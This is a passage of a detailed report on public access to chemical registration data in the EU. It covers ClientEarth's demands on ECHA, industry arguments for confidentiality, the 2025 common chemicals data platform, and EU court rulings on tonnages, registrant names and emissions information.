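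ClientEarth wanted ECHA to publish a tonnage band for each registrant as well as the total for the substance, mainly because a company's tonnage determines which tests it must address. Suppose ten companies each register 10 tonnes of a substance. The public sees a total of 100 tonnes, but none of the ten has to address the additional tests required of a single company registering 100 tonnes. A reader who notices that a study is missing cannot tell whether the companies broke the law or were never required to do the study.

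The legal dispute is about Article 119(2)(b), which requires ECHA to publish "the total tonnage band" within which "a particular substance has been registered". ClientEarth takes this to mean each registrant's own total. It points out that the bands listed in the article match the thresholds that apply to individual companies, and that the article lets the company submitting the information ask for confidentiality. ClientEarth says such requests would make no sense for a combined figure, which could not be sensitive for any one company.

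That last step does not always hold. If a substance has only one registrant, the combined figure is that company's own, and if it has two, each can estimate the other's. ECHA's reading also fits the phrase "a particular substance" at least as well.

ECHA has not met this demand. Its 2024 manual keeps the combined band that ECHA (2012) announced, but is more restrictive than the original plan in one respect. Tracy reported that ECHA intended the total to include companies that had claimed confidentiality if a substance had at least four registrants, since nobody could then work out an individual company's share. ECHA now leaves those companies out.

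ClientEarth also asked for full exposure scenarios, the part of the chemical safety report that covers exposure and precautions for each use. Companies must attach them to the safety data sheet, so ClientEarth argued that ECHA has to publish them unless it accepts a confidentiality claim. In 2017 ECHA left out the exposure estimates and precautions. It had reported that many scenarios were of poor quality. ClientEarth took this to be the explanation and replied that publishing the scenarios would give companies a reason to improve them.

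ECHA has met this demand only in part. In its 2024 manual, ECHA says it publishes "certain elements related to exposure scenarios". Companies can claim confidentiality for a scenario even if they leave the use public. ECHA does not publish the chemical safety report itself.

ClientEarth's third demand was that ECHA publish, for each confidentiality claim, the company's explanation of the harm disclosure would cause and the agency's decision, so that outsiders could challenge the decision. In October 2017 the database contained 1,048 substances with at least one accepted claim, about 6% of the nearly 17,000 registered. A search also returned 800 results where companies had claimed confidentiality over whether they had carried out a chemical safety assessment. ClientEarth could not see how the existence of an assessment could be a business secret.

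ECHA had reported accepting 85% of confidentiality claims, which ClientEarth took as a sign that the agency checked them too lightly. In 2012, it had accepted only about half of those it assessed. ECHA may have become more lenient, but companies may also have learned how to justify their claims to the agency or stopped making hopeless ones. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened without seeing the justifications.

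ECHA's manual provides for showing confidentiality claims to the public, but not the companies' reasons for them, so the demand to publish those reasons remains unmet. Companies can also still ask to hide whether they carried out a safety assessment. ClientEarth wanted companies to prove that disclosure would "actually and seriously" harm them, but Article 119(2) requires them to show only that publication is "potentially harmful". ECHA could publish the reasons without a change in the law, but the stricter test would be harder to justify under the article's wording.

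Finally, ClientEarth wanted ECHA to name companies whose dossiers broke the rules. Between 2009 and 2015, ECHA carried out 1,536 compliance checks to see whether dossiers contained the data REACH requires. It closed 247 of them because the company updated its dossier after receiving a draft decision. The public never saw those drafts. When a company missed the deadline in a final decision, ECHA sent a "statement of non-compliance" to the national authority but did not publish that either. ClientEarth thought this encouraged companies to wait until ECHA caught them. It wanted ECHA to name even companies that corrected their dossiers straight away, and to publish the correction too.

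Naming companies at the draft stage risks error. According to ClientEarth's own review, companies sometimes win appeals against ECHA's final decisions, so some drafts are probably wrong too. Naming only companies that had missed the deadline set in a final decision would avoid many of these errors, but would put less pressure on other companies.

In May 2019, ECHA was still refusing to identify non-compliant companies clearly, according to the EEB. That January, it had started sending decisions to every registrant with a non-compliant dossier rather than mainly to the lead registrant, as Chemycal's *REACH registrants will start receiving dossier evaluation decisions in 2019* explained. ECHA's *Decision on a compliance check* (2022), about an industrial alcohol, is on the agency's website, but its first page does not name the registrants and refers to them only "as listed in the last Appendix".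 It is unclear whether the public can now see such lists.

### When the regulator checks few dossiers

At the time of ClientEarth's review, REACH required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. In 2024 ECHA did 313 compliance checks, covering almost 2,000 registrations and 272 substances, according to JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*. The EEB had counted about 95,000 dossiers in 2019, so ECHA checked roughly 2% of dossiers in 2024. In 2025 it did 190 full checks, according to ChemLinked's *ECHA Updates REACH Evaluation Statistics in 2025*. ECHA concentrates on dossiers that may have gaps or substances that raise concerns, so the share of serious problems it catches is probably higher than the share of dossiers it checks.

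Even so, a company with a weak dossier can expect years to pass before anyone checks it, and may be able to fix the problem quietly if someone does. The penalties are also mild. The EEB said in 2019 that ECHA had revoked only three registrations for missing safety data, and that national authorities usually responded to breaches with verbal or written advice. ClientEarth's *Catch them cause you can* makes a similar complaint about authorisations, citing a 2023 ECHA report that 40% of companies did not meet their obligations.

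Environmental groups therefore see publication as a way to have outsiders check dossiers without ECHA paying them. Publishing the data makes it more likely that someone will notice a gap, and naming the company gives it more reason to fill that gap. If ECHA checked every dossier thoroughly and made companies correct them, outsiders would have much less to find, but people would still have a right to know what they were exposed to, and investors could still avoid companies that made hazardous substances legally.

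Outside reviewers also have limited time, and may choose the same well-known chemicals that ECHA has already prioritised. Comparing the substances they examine with those ECHA has checked would show how much publication adds to the agency's work.

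## The case for protecting registrants' data

The chemical industry accepts that much of a registration dossier should be public. Responding to a European Commission consultation on chemicals data, Cefic (2022) supported ECHA's practice of publishing robust study summaries and said the public should have access to all essential information on chemicals' effects on health and the environment. But it preferred summaries to full study reports and wanted tonnages and commercial relationships to stay confidential.

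Cefic's main argument is that companies pay for research and tests because they expect to earn the money back, and may spend less if rivals can use the results for free. In November 2016, after an EU court ruling on access to emissions information, Cefic's director general, Marco Mensink, asked how a company could invest confidently "when its competitive edge can be given away", according to European Rubber Journal's *EU confidentiality ruling threatens chemicals makers* (2016). By contrast, Cefic had called the General Court's 2015 ruling on exact tonnages balanced, as European Rubber Journal's *EU chemicals body secures protection for sensitive REACH data* (2015) reported.

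The argument that publication discourages spending is stronger for optional spending than for required tests. A company must supply the safety tests that REACH requires or leave the market, so it cannot lawfully skip them because the results will be published. But it might decide against developing a new substance, running extra tests or registering a product that sells in small quantities.

### What competitors could learn from each item

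If a company's name is published, rivals learn who makes or imports a substance. A customer may also learn where its distributor buys the substance, and could then buy directly from that supplier. Trade names carry a similar risk in small markets, where a rival could combine them with other published information to work out who supplies whom.

Some companies also hide their identity from the other registrants of their substance by appointing a third-party representative to negotiate over data. ECHA counts this in their favour if they ask to withhold their name from the public. According to ECHA, another complainant challenged its 2011 plan to publish registrants' names, but the Ombudsman found the agency's reading of the law reasonable.

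The identity of a substance can reveal a formula. ECHA's manual gives a model justification from a fictional coatings company, which tried adding many chemical groups to a plastic's building block before finding one that gave its product special properties. A rival that knew the substance's name could copy those properties without testing the alternatives. It could also guess which alternatives the company had tried and where its research was heading.

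Traces of a chemical in a substance can reveal how a company made or purified it, and the absence of a chemical may rule out a process. Disclosure does the most harm to small companies in new niche markets, which may depend on a single product. The harm shrinks over time, and secrecy sometimes only delays rivals, because they can buy the product and analyse it themselves.

Rivals can learn of a new market from a description of how customers use a substance. Suppliers may also have intended detailed instructions only for their direct customers.

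If ECHA published exact tonnages for each company, they would reveal market shares. Cefic adds that such figures may be sensitive under competition law. Companies that know one another's volumes can more easily agree to limit production and detect when one of them breaks the agreement. Keeping recent tonnages secret may therefore protect customers as well as registrants.

The low number of confidentiality claims suggests that few registrants fear these harms enough to pay the fee and write a justification. It does not show how harmful publishing exact tonnages or full study reports would be, because these stay off the website even without a claim.

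### Illustration: a substance with one registrant

Suppose only one company registers an industrial additive. It makes 640 tonnes a year, directly exports 150 tonnes and immediately uses another 90 tonnes to make a different chemical. ECHA subtracts the exports and the intermediate use, which leaves 400 tonnes, and publishes a total tonnage band of 100 to 1,000 tonnes. Because the company is the only registrant, the total band is also its own.

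If the additive sells for €5 a kilogram, a rival can calculate from the tonnage band that the company's EU sales are worth between €500,000 and €5 million a year. With the exact tonnage, the rival would know the figure was €2 million, which could settle whether to build a competing plant. The band is much less informative, but it still gives rivals, including those outside Europe, a minimum and a maximum they might not otherwise have.

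If a substance has two registrants and the published band is 10 to 100 tonnes, a registrant that sells 95 tonnes knows that the other sells less than 5 tonnes.

A company can also lose some privacy because of other companies' confidentiality claims. If three companies register a substance and two of them successfully withhold their tonnage, ECHA leaves those two out of the total, and the published band then covers only the third company's tonnage. ECHA marks the dossiers that contain such claims, so a rival could work out which company the band describes.

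### Illustration: a shared study and a latecomer

A company that owns a full study report can charge others to use it, even if ECHA has published a summary. ECHA (2016) warned that other parties hold intellectual property or other rights over some of the data on its website. It gave the warning when announcing that it had supplied Cefic with selected non-confidential data for AMBIT, a software tool meant to help companies avoid unnecessary animal tests. Industry therefore also benefits from reusing published data.

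Suppose four companies split the €200,000 cost of a 90-day rat study, paying €50,000 each, and ECHA publishes the robust study summary. A fifth company that wants to register the same substance could copy the summary into its own dossier, and the scientific content might look complete.

Under Article 10, a company that registers a substance later would normally need the full study report or permission to refer to it. That permission lets the company rely on the study in its registration without owning it. If four companies have each paid €50,000 for a study and all five agree to share the cost equally, the latecomer pays €40,000 and each of the original four gets €10,000 back.

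The study's owners and the latecomer may disagree about what it is worth. ECHA describes two common ways to value a study, using either the cost of repeating it today or its original cost, if the owners can prove it. If repeating the study would cost €200,000 today and it originally cost €120,000, the latecomer's equal one-fifth share would be €40,000 by the first method and €24,000 by the second.

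The original companies cannot use the study to keep the latecomer out of the market permanently. If negotiations fail, ECHA can let the latecomer refer to data from animal tests, provided the latecomer pays a share of the cost. The owners can claim that share in national courts. ECHA's *Guidance on data sharing* (2022) covers these disputes and how to challenge ECHA's decisions. REACH therefore protects the owners' right to payment more than their control over who uses the study.

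The latecomer could still falsely confirm to ECHA that it has the right to use the study. Publishing registrants' names makes this riskier, because the study's owners can look up who has registered the substance and check whether each company has paid.

### A company's complaint to the Ombudsman

A German company that represented several chemical subsidiaries tested the free-riding argument in complaint 1826/2010/VL to the European Ombudsman. It had registered a substance on 18 January 2010. On 12 May, someone asked ECHA for documents about the substance, as part of a public consultation meant to avoid unnecessary animal tests. ECHA consulted the company, which raised five objections:

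- disclosure would damage its commercial interests and intellectual property
- it had put a lot of work into producing the information, which deserved special protection
- competitors could take a free ride on the dossier, which was an asset in itself
- disclosure before the registration deadline would penalise it for registering early and help companies that waited
- even a filtered dossier contained more than people needed for an informed debate about animal tests

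ECHA released only the information that Article 119(1) requires it to publish in every case. It said that it had no discretion to withhold this information, which covered only basic properties and was not enough for a rival to put together a proper dossier. Rivals also could not copy the information into their own dossiers without possessing the full study report or having permission to refer to it.

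The company replied that ECHA had released study summaries and that some details pointed to its production sites and could identify it. The Ombudsman accepted ECHA's distinction between study results and study summaries. She also thought REACH's rules on sharing data and costs appeared to address free-riding. In December 2013 she found no maladministration, although ECHA had given the company less than the required five working days to comment. She reminded ECHA of this minimum and suggested that it warn registrants not to put confidential information in fields it would publish.

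ECHA also pointed out that when the company later updated its dossier, in April 2011, it did not ask for confidentiality for the disputed study record or remove the alleged references to its production sites. ECHA then published more detail than the original requester had received.

This makes it less likely that the company expected lasting harm from publication, but it fits the fourth objection. The company had asked ECHA to delay publishing the dossier until 30 November 2010, the first REACH registration deadline for existing substances. By April 2011 that deadline had passed, so publication could no longer help rivals preparing to meet it.

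ECHA could say that basic properties were not enough for a dossier, but the decision also leaves open whether that is true of the robust study summaries ECHA now publishes, which contain much more. Where ECHA publishes one, the study's owners depend mainly on other companies obeying the rule about possession and permission.

### Where cost sharing does not help

REACH's cost-sharing rules cover only companies that register under REACH. If a company outside the EU uses the published rat study summary to register the substance in its own country, Article 10 does not apply, and the four companies that paid for the study may get nothing. Whether the foreign company can register this way depends on whether its own authorities ask for the full report or proof of permission to use it.

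The OECD, whose members include many of the large chemical-producing countries, has tried to deal with this through its 1983 *Recommendation concerning the Protection of Proprietary Rights to Data*, which covers data that companies submit when they notify authorities of new chemicals. In later background to the recommendation, the OECD noted that more and more of the countries following it were posting full study summaries online. But OECD recommendations are not legally binding, and this one does not cover the many REACH registrations for chemicals that were already on the market.

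A company worried about foreign rivals can ask ECHA to withhold a study summary. ECHA's manual mentions that competitors elsewhere in the world may learn about the European market, but only in its discussion of tonnages. The manual does not list foreign free-riding among the factors for study summaries, although a company could still try to explain that harm in its justification. Cefic gives no example of a company losing money this way. Foreign registrations that relied on ECHA's summaries without the owners' permission would be much better evidence.

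Protection has gaps inside the EU too. Cefic says that REACH has a clear rule against free-riding for data submitted in registrations, but not in its other procedures. For instance, a company might submit a new study to argue against a proposed restriction on its substance. If the study became public, a rival selling the same substance could benefit from it without paying for it.

Cefic's proposed remedy is an "originator" principle. Authorities could reuse a study under another law, but it would remain subject to the rules and confidentiality decisions that applied when the company first submitted it. A rival could use the study to get its own product approved only if it proved it had the right to.

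The right to payment also expires after 12 years, when other companies can use a study summary from a REACH registration to register the same substance for free. The summaries in the complainant's original 2010 dossier reached that age in January 2022. ECHA says the same of summaries that companies submitted under the 1967 directive on new chemicals. Withholding summaries of these older studies therefore no longer helps the owner recover part of their cost under REACH, though it might still protect the owner in other countries.

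### Cefic's objections to publishing more

EU food law requires more disclosure than REACH. Under a 2019 regulation, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) publishes the scientific studies behind applications to approve products such as food additives. It withholds information only if the applicant shows that publication could cause significant harm. Cefic opposed extending this system to chemicals, partly because it was unclear whether companies could realistically meet that test.

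Cefic also argued that the system had slowed EFSA. The agency finished 82.8% of its scientific assessments of regulated products on time in 2019, before the new rules applied, but only 63% in 2022, according to preliminary results presented that June. The regulation also requires companies to notify EFSA of studies, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from publication.

Cefic also worried that having to report planned studies could reveal a company's research plans, and that the company might have to revise its notification as the product changed. It was prepared to accept notification only for tests on vertebrate animals. The 2025 law that requires companies to notify ECHA of planned safety studies also covers other tests.

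Cefic argued that publishing more data might mainly benefit businesses. Industry and law firms made 54% of the requests for ECHA's documents in 2021 (about 33 of 61). At EFSA, they made roughly 30% of requests in 2017, while environmental and other non-governmental organisations and members of the public made nearly 40%.

ECHA's figures suggest that businesses value documents that are not on its website, which is consistent with Cefic's argument about competitors. But Cefic does not say which documents businesses requested, or whether they wanted them to compete, comply with the law or prepare a court case. The figures also don't reliably show who would read the documents if ECHA published them, because a company with lawyers can file a request much more easily than someone living near a chemical plant.

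## The case for leaving the full file to regulators

Under a middle position, the public gets a standard extract from every dossier, while the authorities see the rest and act on it. REACH already works partly this way, but ECHA still has to decide case by case on confidentiality claims and requests for documents.

The EU took this approach further in 2025 with "one substance, one assessment", a package of three laws intended to make EU bodies assess a chemical consistently, whichever law they apply. One of them, Regulation 2025/2455, creates a common data platform to which only authorities will have full access. According to its preamble, the data withheld from the public could be commercially sensitive, and nobody has assessed whether they are confidential. Information can therefore stay hidden from the public even if no company has asked for confidentiality.

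### Reasons to rely on officials

Some checks require confidential data, which officials can use without publishing. For example, a laboratory's test sample has to match the product on the market, and Cefic points out that showing this takes detailed information on the sample's composition. Suppose the rats in the invented study received a purified sample, but the company's product contains 3% of a toxic impurity. The study would probably make the product look safer than it is. An official who compared the two compositions might spot the problem and get ECHA to order a new test, and competitors would learn nothing about how the company makes the substance.

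A fixed extract would also be cheap to run. If every company had to follow the same list, software could do most of the work ECHA's staff now do on individual claims and requests.

The saving would be modest at present, though. ECHA received 98 requests for documents in 2019 and 61 in 2021, according to Cefic, and few dossiers contain confidentiality claims. A fixed rule would also give the maker of a decades-old solvent the same protection as a small firm whose only product is a new coating, although publication would harm the small firm far more.

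Companies may also report more fully if they know that competitors will not read what they write. But confidentiality does not make them less worried about the regulator. A registrant with doubts about an old study may stay quiet mainly because ECHA could order an expensive new one.

### What each authority can see

ECHA receives the whole dossier, including the parts it keeps off its website. Under Article 20 of REACH, it tells a company's national authority when the company's dossier is available in the ECHA database. National authorities also evaluate selected substances that might pose a risk.

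The new platform will open the dossiers to many more officials. Under Article 19 of the European Union's platform regulation, all the data will be available to the Commission, the national authorities responsible for the chemicals laws the regulation covers, and five EU agencies: ECHA, the food safety agency EFSA, the European Environment Agency, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work. The agencies' management boards do not get access. ECHA must design the platform so that auditors can trace who has looked at confidential data.

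Legislators considered some information too sensitive to share even among these officials. The platform will leave out the details of finished cosmetic products and the exact composition of hazardous mixtures, which companies report to national bodies that deal with poisonings.

| Information | ECHA | Other authorities | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published part of a dossier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
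| Part of a dossier kept off ECHA's website | Yes | Yes, through the platform | Only by requesting documents |
| Notice of a planned study, before a dossier arrives | Yes, from November 2027 | Yes, from November 2027 | No |
| Full study report kept by a company | On demand | National authority can demand it | No |

Full study reports are the main information that even ECHA does not routinely receive. Article 36 of REACH requires companies to keep the information they need to carry out their duties until at least 10 years after they last make, import, supply or use a substance, and to hand it over if ECHA or the authority in their own country asks. A company that only has permission to refer to someone else's study may not have the report, and the authority would then have to ask the owner.

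ECHA can also require data that do not exist yet. If a compliance check shows that a dossier lacks a required test, ECHA can order the company to supply it. If a national authority evaluating a substance has a specific concern, ECHA can demand tests beyond the standard requirements.

If ECHA collected more full study reports to check companies' summaries, outsiders could request those reports too, although ECHA could still refuse on commercial grounds.

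### Sharing data between authorities

The platform will draw on more than 70 EU laws, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Establishing a common data platform on chemicals in Europe* (2026). ECHA will add every REACH registration dossier, including older ones and their confidential parts. EFSA will supply dossiers on pesticides and food, and the European Environment Agency will supply measurements of pollution in air and water. EMA will send information on the active substances of certain medicines, including environmental risk assessments and non-clinical safety data, according to its *One substance*.

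Officials could use these data to check a registrant's assumptions. For example, if a company's safety report predicts that almost none of a substance will reach rivers, an official could compare that prediction with river measurements.

When authorities share data, a label shows whether the data are public. Suppose ECHA has accepted a company's request to withhold the summary of the invented rat study, and EFSA is assessing the same substance in food packaging. EFSA will be able to read the summary on the platform and use it. Under Article 20(3), it may not publish the summary without the consent of the "originator", which the EU regulation defines as the authority responsible for assessing confidentiality under the original law. Here the originator is ECHA, and the company that paid for the study has no veto of its own.

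EU food law normally requires EFSA to publish confidential information if its conclusions about foreseeable health effects depend on it. The preamble to the platform regulation limits such exceptions to data that companies submitted under the same law. EFSA therefore could not use the food-law exception to publish the rat study summary, even if its opinion on the packaging depended on the summary. Readers of that opinion would have to trust EFSA's account of evidence they could not see.

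Article 20(2) also stops authorities from using one company's data to meet another company's obligations, unless an existing law allows it. A rival seeking approval for its own packaging cannot simply cite the rat study on the platform to EFSA.

The public will mainly gain convenience from the platform. Information now spread across several agencies' websites will be searchable in one place, free of charge. The platform will also include some new information, including the results of studies that ECHA commissions.

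Notices of planned studies will become public only after the company submits the related dossier, and the company can still keep parts of them confidential. If it abandons the dossier, perhaps because a test went badly, the notice stays secret, so the authorities would know that the study had taken place but the public would not.

Members of the European Parliament disagreed about how far the platform should serve outsiders. An amendment from December 2024, recorded by the legislative tracking website Parltrack, would have listed "scrutiny by interested parties" among the platform's aims. Another amendment on Parltrack would have had authorities "prioritise and protect" confidentiality. The final preamble does not mention scrutiny by interested parties but includes a milder sentence on protecting confidential data.

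### What had started by late 2026

The Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* on 7 December 2023. On 12 June 2025, the Council announced a provisional agreement with the Parliament, the National Law Review reported. *Nota Eu-Osha pacchetto OSOA sostanze chimiche, piattaforma*, from the Italian news site Quotidiano Sicurezza, lists the two laws that accompany the platform regulation as Directive 2025/2456 and Regulation 2025/2457. They reassign scientific work among the EU agencies and require the agencies to cooperate more closely.

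| Date | Step under Regulation 2025/2455 |
|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | The Parliament and the Council sign the regulation |
| 1 January 2026 | The regulation enters into force (Article 33) |
| 2 July 2026 | Deadline for the Commission's plan of which data to add and when (Article 4) |
| 2 January 2027 | Deadline for an early warning system for new chemical risks (Article 22) |
| 2 November 2027 | Companies and laboratories must start notifying studies (Article 26) |
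| 2 January 2029 | Deadline for the platform, including all REACH dossiers (Article 3 and Annex IV) |
| 2 January 2036 | Deadline for adding most other older data (Article 3) |

As of October 2026, the regulation is in force, but most of its practical effects are still to come. Since January, researchers with EU funding have had to send the European Environment Agency any data they collect on chemicals in people's blood or urine. Companies do not yet have to notify their studies, and ECHA has more than two years left to finish the platform.

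### Who should decide later requests

If several authorities hold the same confidential summary, a person who wants to read it could ask each of them in turn. In 2022, Cefic proposed that the authorities refer all such requests to the one that first accepted the confidentiality claim. It compared this to an existing rule that lets a member state ask an EU institution not to release the state's documents without the state's agreement. Cefic argued that decisions would then be consistent and companies could predict how authorities would treat their data.

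The final law largely follows this proposal. Under Article 3(13), requests for data on the platform go to the body responsible for those data, so ECHA would handle a request for the rat study summary. Cefic also wanted a different department, the agency's executive director or its Board of Appeal to decide challenges to refusals, but the platform regulation does not require this.

The environmental group ClientEarth complained in 2017 that ECHA accepted confidentiality claims too readily. If ECHA does so, every other authority now has to respect the result. ClientEarth wanted ECHA to publish the reasons for each decision, which would at least let outsiders see why it had accepted a claim.

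ECHA has to consider each new request under the general law on access to documents, which gives some protection against old mistakes. Suppose ECHA agreed to withhold a study summary when factories were the only users of a substance, and EFSA later finds the substance in food. Someone who asks for the summary can argue that the public interest in reading it has grown. But the requester would first need to know that the summary exists and matters, and EFSA may be the only body able to tell them.

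### Whether regulators will check

The main objection is that confidential data protect nobody unless officials read them. ECHA has full access to its dossiers but checks only a small share each year. Germany's screening of large-volume dossiers shows that officials can find many gaps when a government pays them to look. However, the platform regulation allows authorities to use the data without requiring them to check anything.

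Even a well-staffed agency may not want to act, perhaps because a dispute with a large company would be slow and expensive. Publishing the evidence lets outsiders complain if the agency ignores it, whereas they might otherwise never find out that there was anything to act on.

Supporters of regulator-only disclosure can reply that ECHA will no longer be the only body examining the dossiers. Officials at EFSA or a national authority may read a dossier for their own purposes and notice something ECHA missed. Study notifications will also help them spot missing studies, because companies and laboratories must each give notice of the same study.

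This check has gaps. Laboratories outside the EU have to notify studies only if their country has agreed to it, so officials will have only the company's own notice for many foreign tests. Legislators also declined to copy the consequences that EU food law attaches to failing to notify a study, and left each member state to set its own penalties.

Regulators will also be able to test companies' evidence directly. Under Article 24 of the European Union's regulation, ECHA can commission studies, and companies must provide samples free of charge. The Commission can ask ECHA to verify the evidence behind an assessment when there is serious controversy or conflicting results. In 2022, Cefic doubted that such a power would add much, since authorities could already order companies to do tests. It also wanted the EU budget to pay for any studies. ECHA may use the power only if it cannot get the results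 another way, so it will probably verify few of the studies in its database.

These measures give regulators better tools but put less pressure on those unwilling to act. The early warning system adds the most pressure, because authorities must consider acting within nine months of each annual report and give a justification if they decide not to. Article 22 does not require the justification to be public.

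The public could also monitor the regulators without seeing companies' confidential data. Article 10 requires ECHA to publish a record of each formal regulatory process, with the chemical's identity, the body in charge, the current status and the outcome. Outsiders could see from these records which substances authorities had examined and how long they took. The records need not name the companies involved, and the public will not see processes that authorities planned but never started.

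## When courts have ordered or refused disclosure

Disclosure cases often depend on who has to persuade the court. The EU General Court's *AQ v ECHA* (2025) restates the general rule that an EU body refusing to release a document must explain how disclosure could "specifically and actually" undermine a protected interest, such as a company's business. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical. A company that opposes disclosure must provide the same kind of explanation. A requester who claims an overriding public interest in disclosure must identify that interest.

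Article 118(2) of REACH presumes that disclosing exact tonnages and certain other information would cause harm, which shifts the burden to the requester. For information on emissions into the environment, Regulation 1367/2006, which applies the Aarhus Convention to EU bodies, instead presumes an overriding public interest in disclosure. Except in the case of investigations, a company therefore can't keep such information secret even if it can prove harm.

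The General Court hears challenges to ECHA's refusals. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, hears any appeal on points of law.

### The request for data on 356 substances

On 1 December 2010, ChemSec asked ECHA for three items of information on each of 356 substances:

- the names and contact details of the companies that made or imported it
- the exact tonnage that they made or put on the market
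- the total tonnage band, if ECHA would not release the exact tonnage

By ChemSec's count, 311 of the substances could cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction. Another 17 persisted in the environment and built up in living things, and the remaining 28 raised equivalent concern.

ECHA refused on 22 December, a day after the Commission's legal service had advised that ECHA had to publish registrants' names. ClientEarth joined ChemSec in asking ECHA to reconsider, but ECHA confirmed its refusal in a letter on 4 March 2011. It enclosed a table of the tonnage bands in individual dossiers, which it had compiled by hand, and warned that it could not guarantee the figures.

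The two groups sued on 6 May 2011, three days after ECHA decided to start publishing names. Cefic intervened on ECHA's side, as did the Commission on one point. Denmark applied to support the groups but later withdrew.

ECHA first tried to have the case dismissed without a ruling on the merits. It argued, among other things, that the groups had asked for information rather than documents, so the law on access to documents did not apply and there was no decision to challenge. The General Court disagreed, because the groups had asked for clearly defined information on listed substances and ECHA had refused to provide it. If ECHA had won this point, it could have avoided judicial review of many refusals by classing requests for specific facts as general enquiries.

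During the case, ECHA published total tonnage bands and most of the names. When the court gave judgment on 23 September 2015, almost five years after the request, the main open questions were the exact tonnages and the names of 95 registrants who had asked for confidentiality.

### The ruling on names

ECHA had argued that naming a manufacturer or importer could reveal its links with its customers, and Article 118(2) presumes that disclosing such links is harmful. The court did not examine whether a name reveals them. It held that Article 119(2) deals with names more specifically and requires ECHA to publish them unless it accepts a confidentiality claim, so ECHA could not rely on the presumption in Article 118(2) to withhold names.

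ECHA had also argued that it was still reviewing its policy on names and that early disclosure would seriously undermine this decision. The court replied that the names were not information about the decision-making process. ECHA could have released them and still decided what to put on its website. ECHA had cited an "extraordinarily high" workload too, but the court held that the exception for decision-making does not protect an agency from too much work.

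The court found that there was nothing left to decide about the companies whose details were on ECHA's website on 23 April 2014. It annulled ECHA's refusal to disclose the information that was not public on that date.

The groups won, but the court annulled ECHA's refusal without ordering it to publish the 95 names. The court's reasoning concerned a refusal that ECHA had made when the companies had not claimed confidentiality, and the 95 registrants had since made such claims. Under the judgment, ECHA could still withhold a name if it accepted the company's reasons, but it could no longer presume that names were generally sensitive.

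### The ruling on exact tonnages

The groups argued that ECHA had not shown how disclosure would harm the companies behind each of the 356 substances. This would have been a strong objection under the general rule, but the EU's courts have long allowed public bodies to rely on general presumptions about certain categories of document, so they can answer a large request without examining every page. The General Court thought relying on a presumption was even more justified for tonnages, because legislators had written it into REACH.

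Because of the presumption, ECHA didn't have to examine each substance separately, consider releasing some of the figures, or consult the companies. A requester can defeat the presumption by showing that it does not apply to the information requested, or that an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The groups had offered nothing specific about any of the substances, so the court did not have to consider how strong such evidence must be.

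As a result, companies with no objection to disclosure may never get the chance to say so. Some probably wouldn't object. The exporter in the *AQ* case, for example, fought to keep its name secret but agreed to let ECHA release the quantities it expected to export.

The groups argued that disclosure was in the public interest because people should know that hundreds of thousands of tonnes of highly toxic substances were on the market, and because this knowledge would increase the pressure to replace them. The court accepted that access to environmental information "plays an essential role in a democratic society", but rejected the argument because the groups could have said the same about almost any hazardous chemical. They needed to identify circumstances that made disclosure of these tonnages a matter of "particularly pressing concern".

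They had also not explained why the total tonnage bands would not be enough. In IEMA's *European court rules against release toxic substances data*, ChemSec's director called publishing the volumes a logical next step, since people already knew which substances companies produced. But publishing the names makes exact tonnages more sensitive, because rivals can more easily link them to a company.

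A narrower request might have had a better chance. Suppose scientists find a hazardous substance in a river at levels that its known uses do not seem to explain. If the tonnage band is 100 to 1,000 tonnes, those uses might account for the pollution at 900 tonnes but not at 150. A requester could then explain why the exact figure is needed to tell whether the known uses account for the pollution. The court did not rule on facts like these, so it is unclear whether they would be enough.

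The ruling puts requesters in a difficult position, because they have to explain why a figure matters before they have seen it. The published bands make this easier, unless every registrant has withheld its tonnage.

### Why tonnage did not count as emissions

The groups argued that exact tonnages were information on emissions because a company loses control of a substance once it sells it, and the substance will inevitably come into contact with people and the environment. If the court had agreed, the groups would have won without having to prove a pressing public interest.

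The General Court rejected this. In its view, making or selling a substance did not in itself release it. A release had to be "real or actual and not merely potential", so even if selling a substance increased the risk of a release, that did not count as an emission. Contact with people was not enough either, because an emission had to affect the environment, or be likely to.

The court gave the example of intermediates, which do not enter the environment if used as intended. It accepted that all other substances are liable to do so at some point in their life cycle, but held that this did not make the tonnage sold information on emissions.

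As a fallback, the groups relied on Regulation 1367/2006, which requires exceptions to access to be interpreted restrictively when a request concerns environmental information, even if it does not concern emissions. But the court read this requirement as applying to exceptions other than the one for commercial interests. Showing that commercially sensitive information relates to emissions therefore helps a requester much more than showing only that it is environmental.

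### Why the groups could not use an access request to get tonnage bands

In March 2011 ECHA had not yet decided how to calculate total tonnage bands, so it told the groups that it did not hold the bands. The groups replied that ECHA ought to hold them, because Article 119(2) required it to publish them.

The court sided with ECHA because answering the request would have required the agency to gather figures from all the dossiers and calculate a total. The right of access covers only existing documents, so a requester cannot make an agency create data. In paragraph 252 of the judgment, the court added that REACH does not link the duty to publish information online with the right to request documents. Someone who thinks ECHA is failing to publish what it should therefore cannot enforce that duty by requesting access.

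This gives a slow agency an advantage. If ECHA must publish a figure but has not calculated it, a request for it will fail, however long the delay. A member of the public could complain to the Ombudsman about the delay, but the Ombudsman's decisions do not have the force of a court judgment. In this case the delay ended while the groups were still in court.

The court also did not rule on the groups' argument that Article 119(2) requires a band for each registrant. It dismissed this part of the case because ECHA did not have the total bands, and it did not decide how the law defines them. ClientEarth could therefore still make the argument in its 2017 review.

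### The wider definition of emissions in 2016

Fourteen months later, the Court of Justice gave two judgments on the meaning of "emissions". Both concerned pesticides, but the rules the Court interpreted also apply to other chemicals. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *When a person requests access to environmental documents* (2016) summarises both judgments.

Case C-673/13 P concerned a request by Greenpeace's Dutch organisation and Pesticide Action Network Europe for Commission documents on the EU's first approval of glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. The Commission released the documents except for part of a draft assessment by Germany, which contained details of glyphosate's composition, its impurities and how companies made it. According to von Holleben's *Judgment of the General Court of the EU on Access to Information*, the Commission argued that it had already taken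 the public interest into account, because the parts it released showed the possible effects of glyphosate emissions. The General Court ruled for the two groups in 2013, and the Commission appealed.

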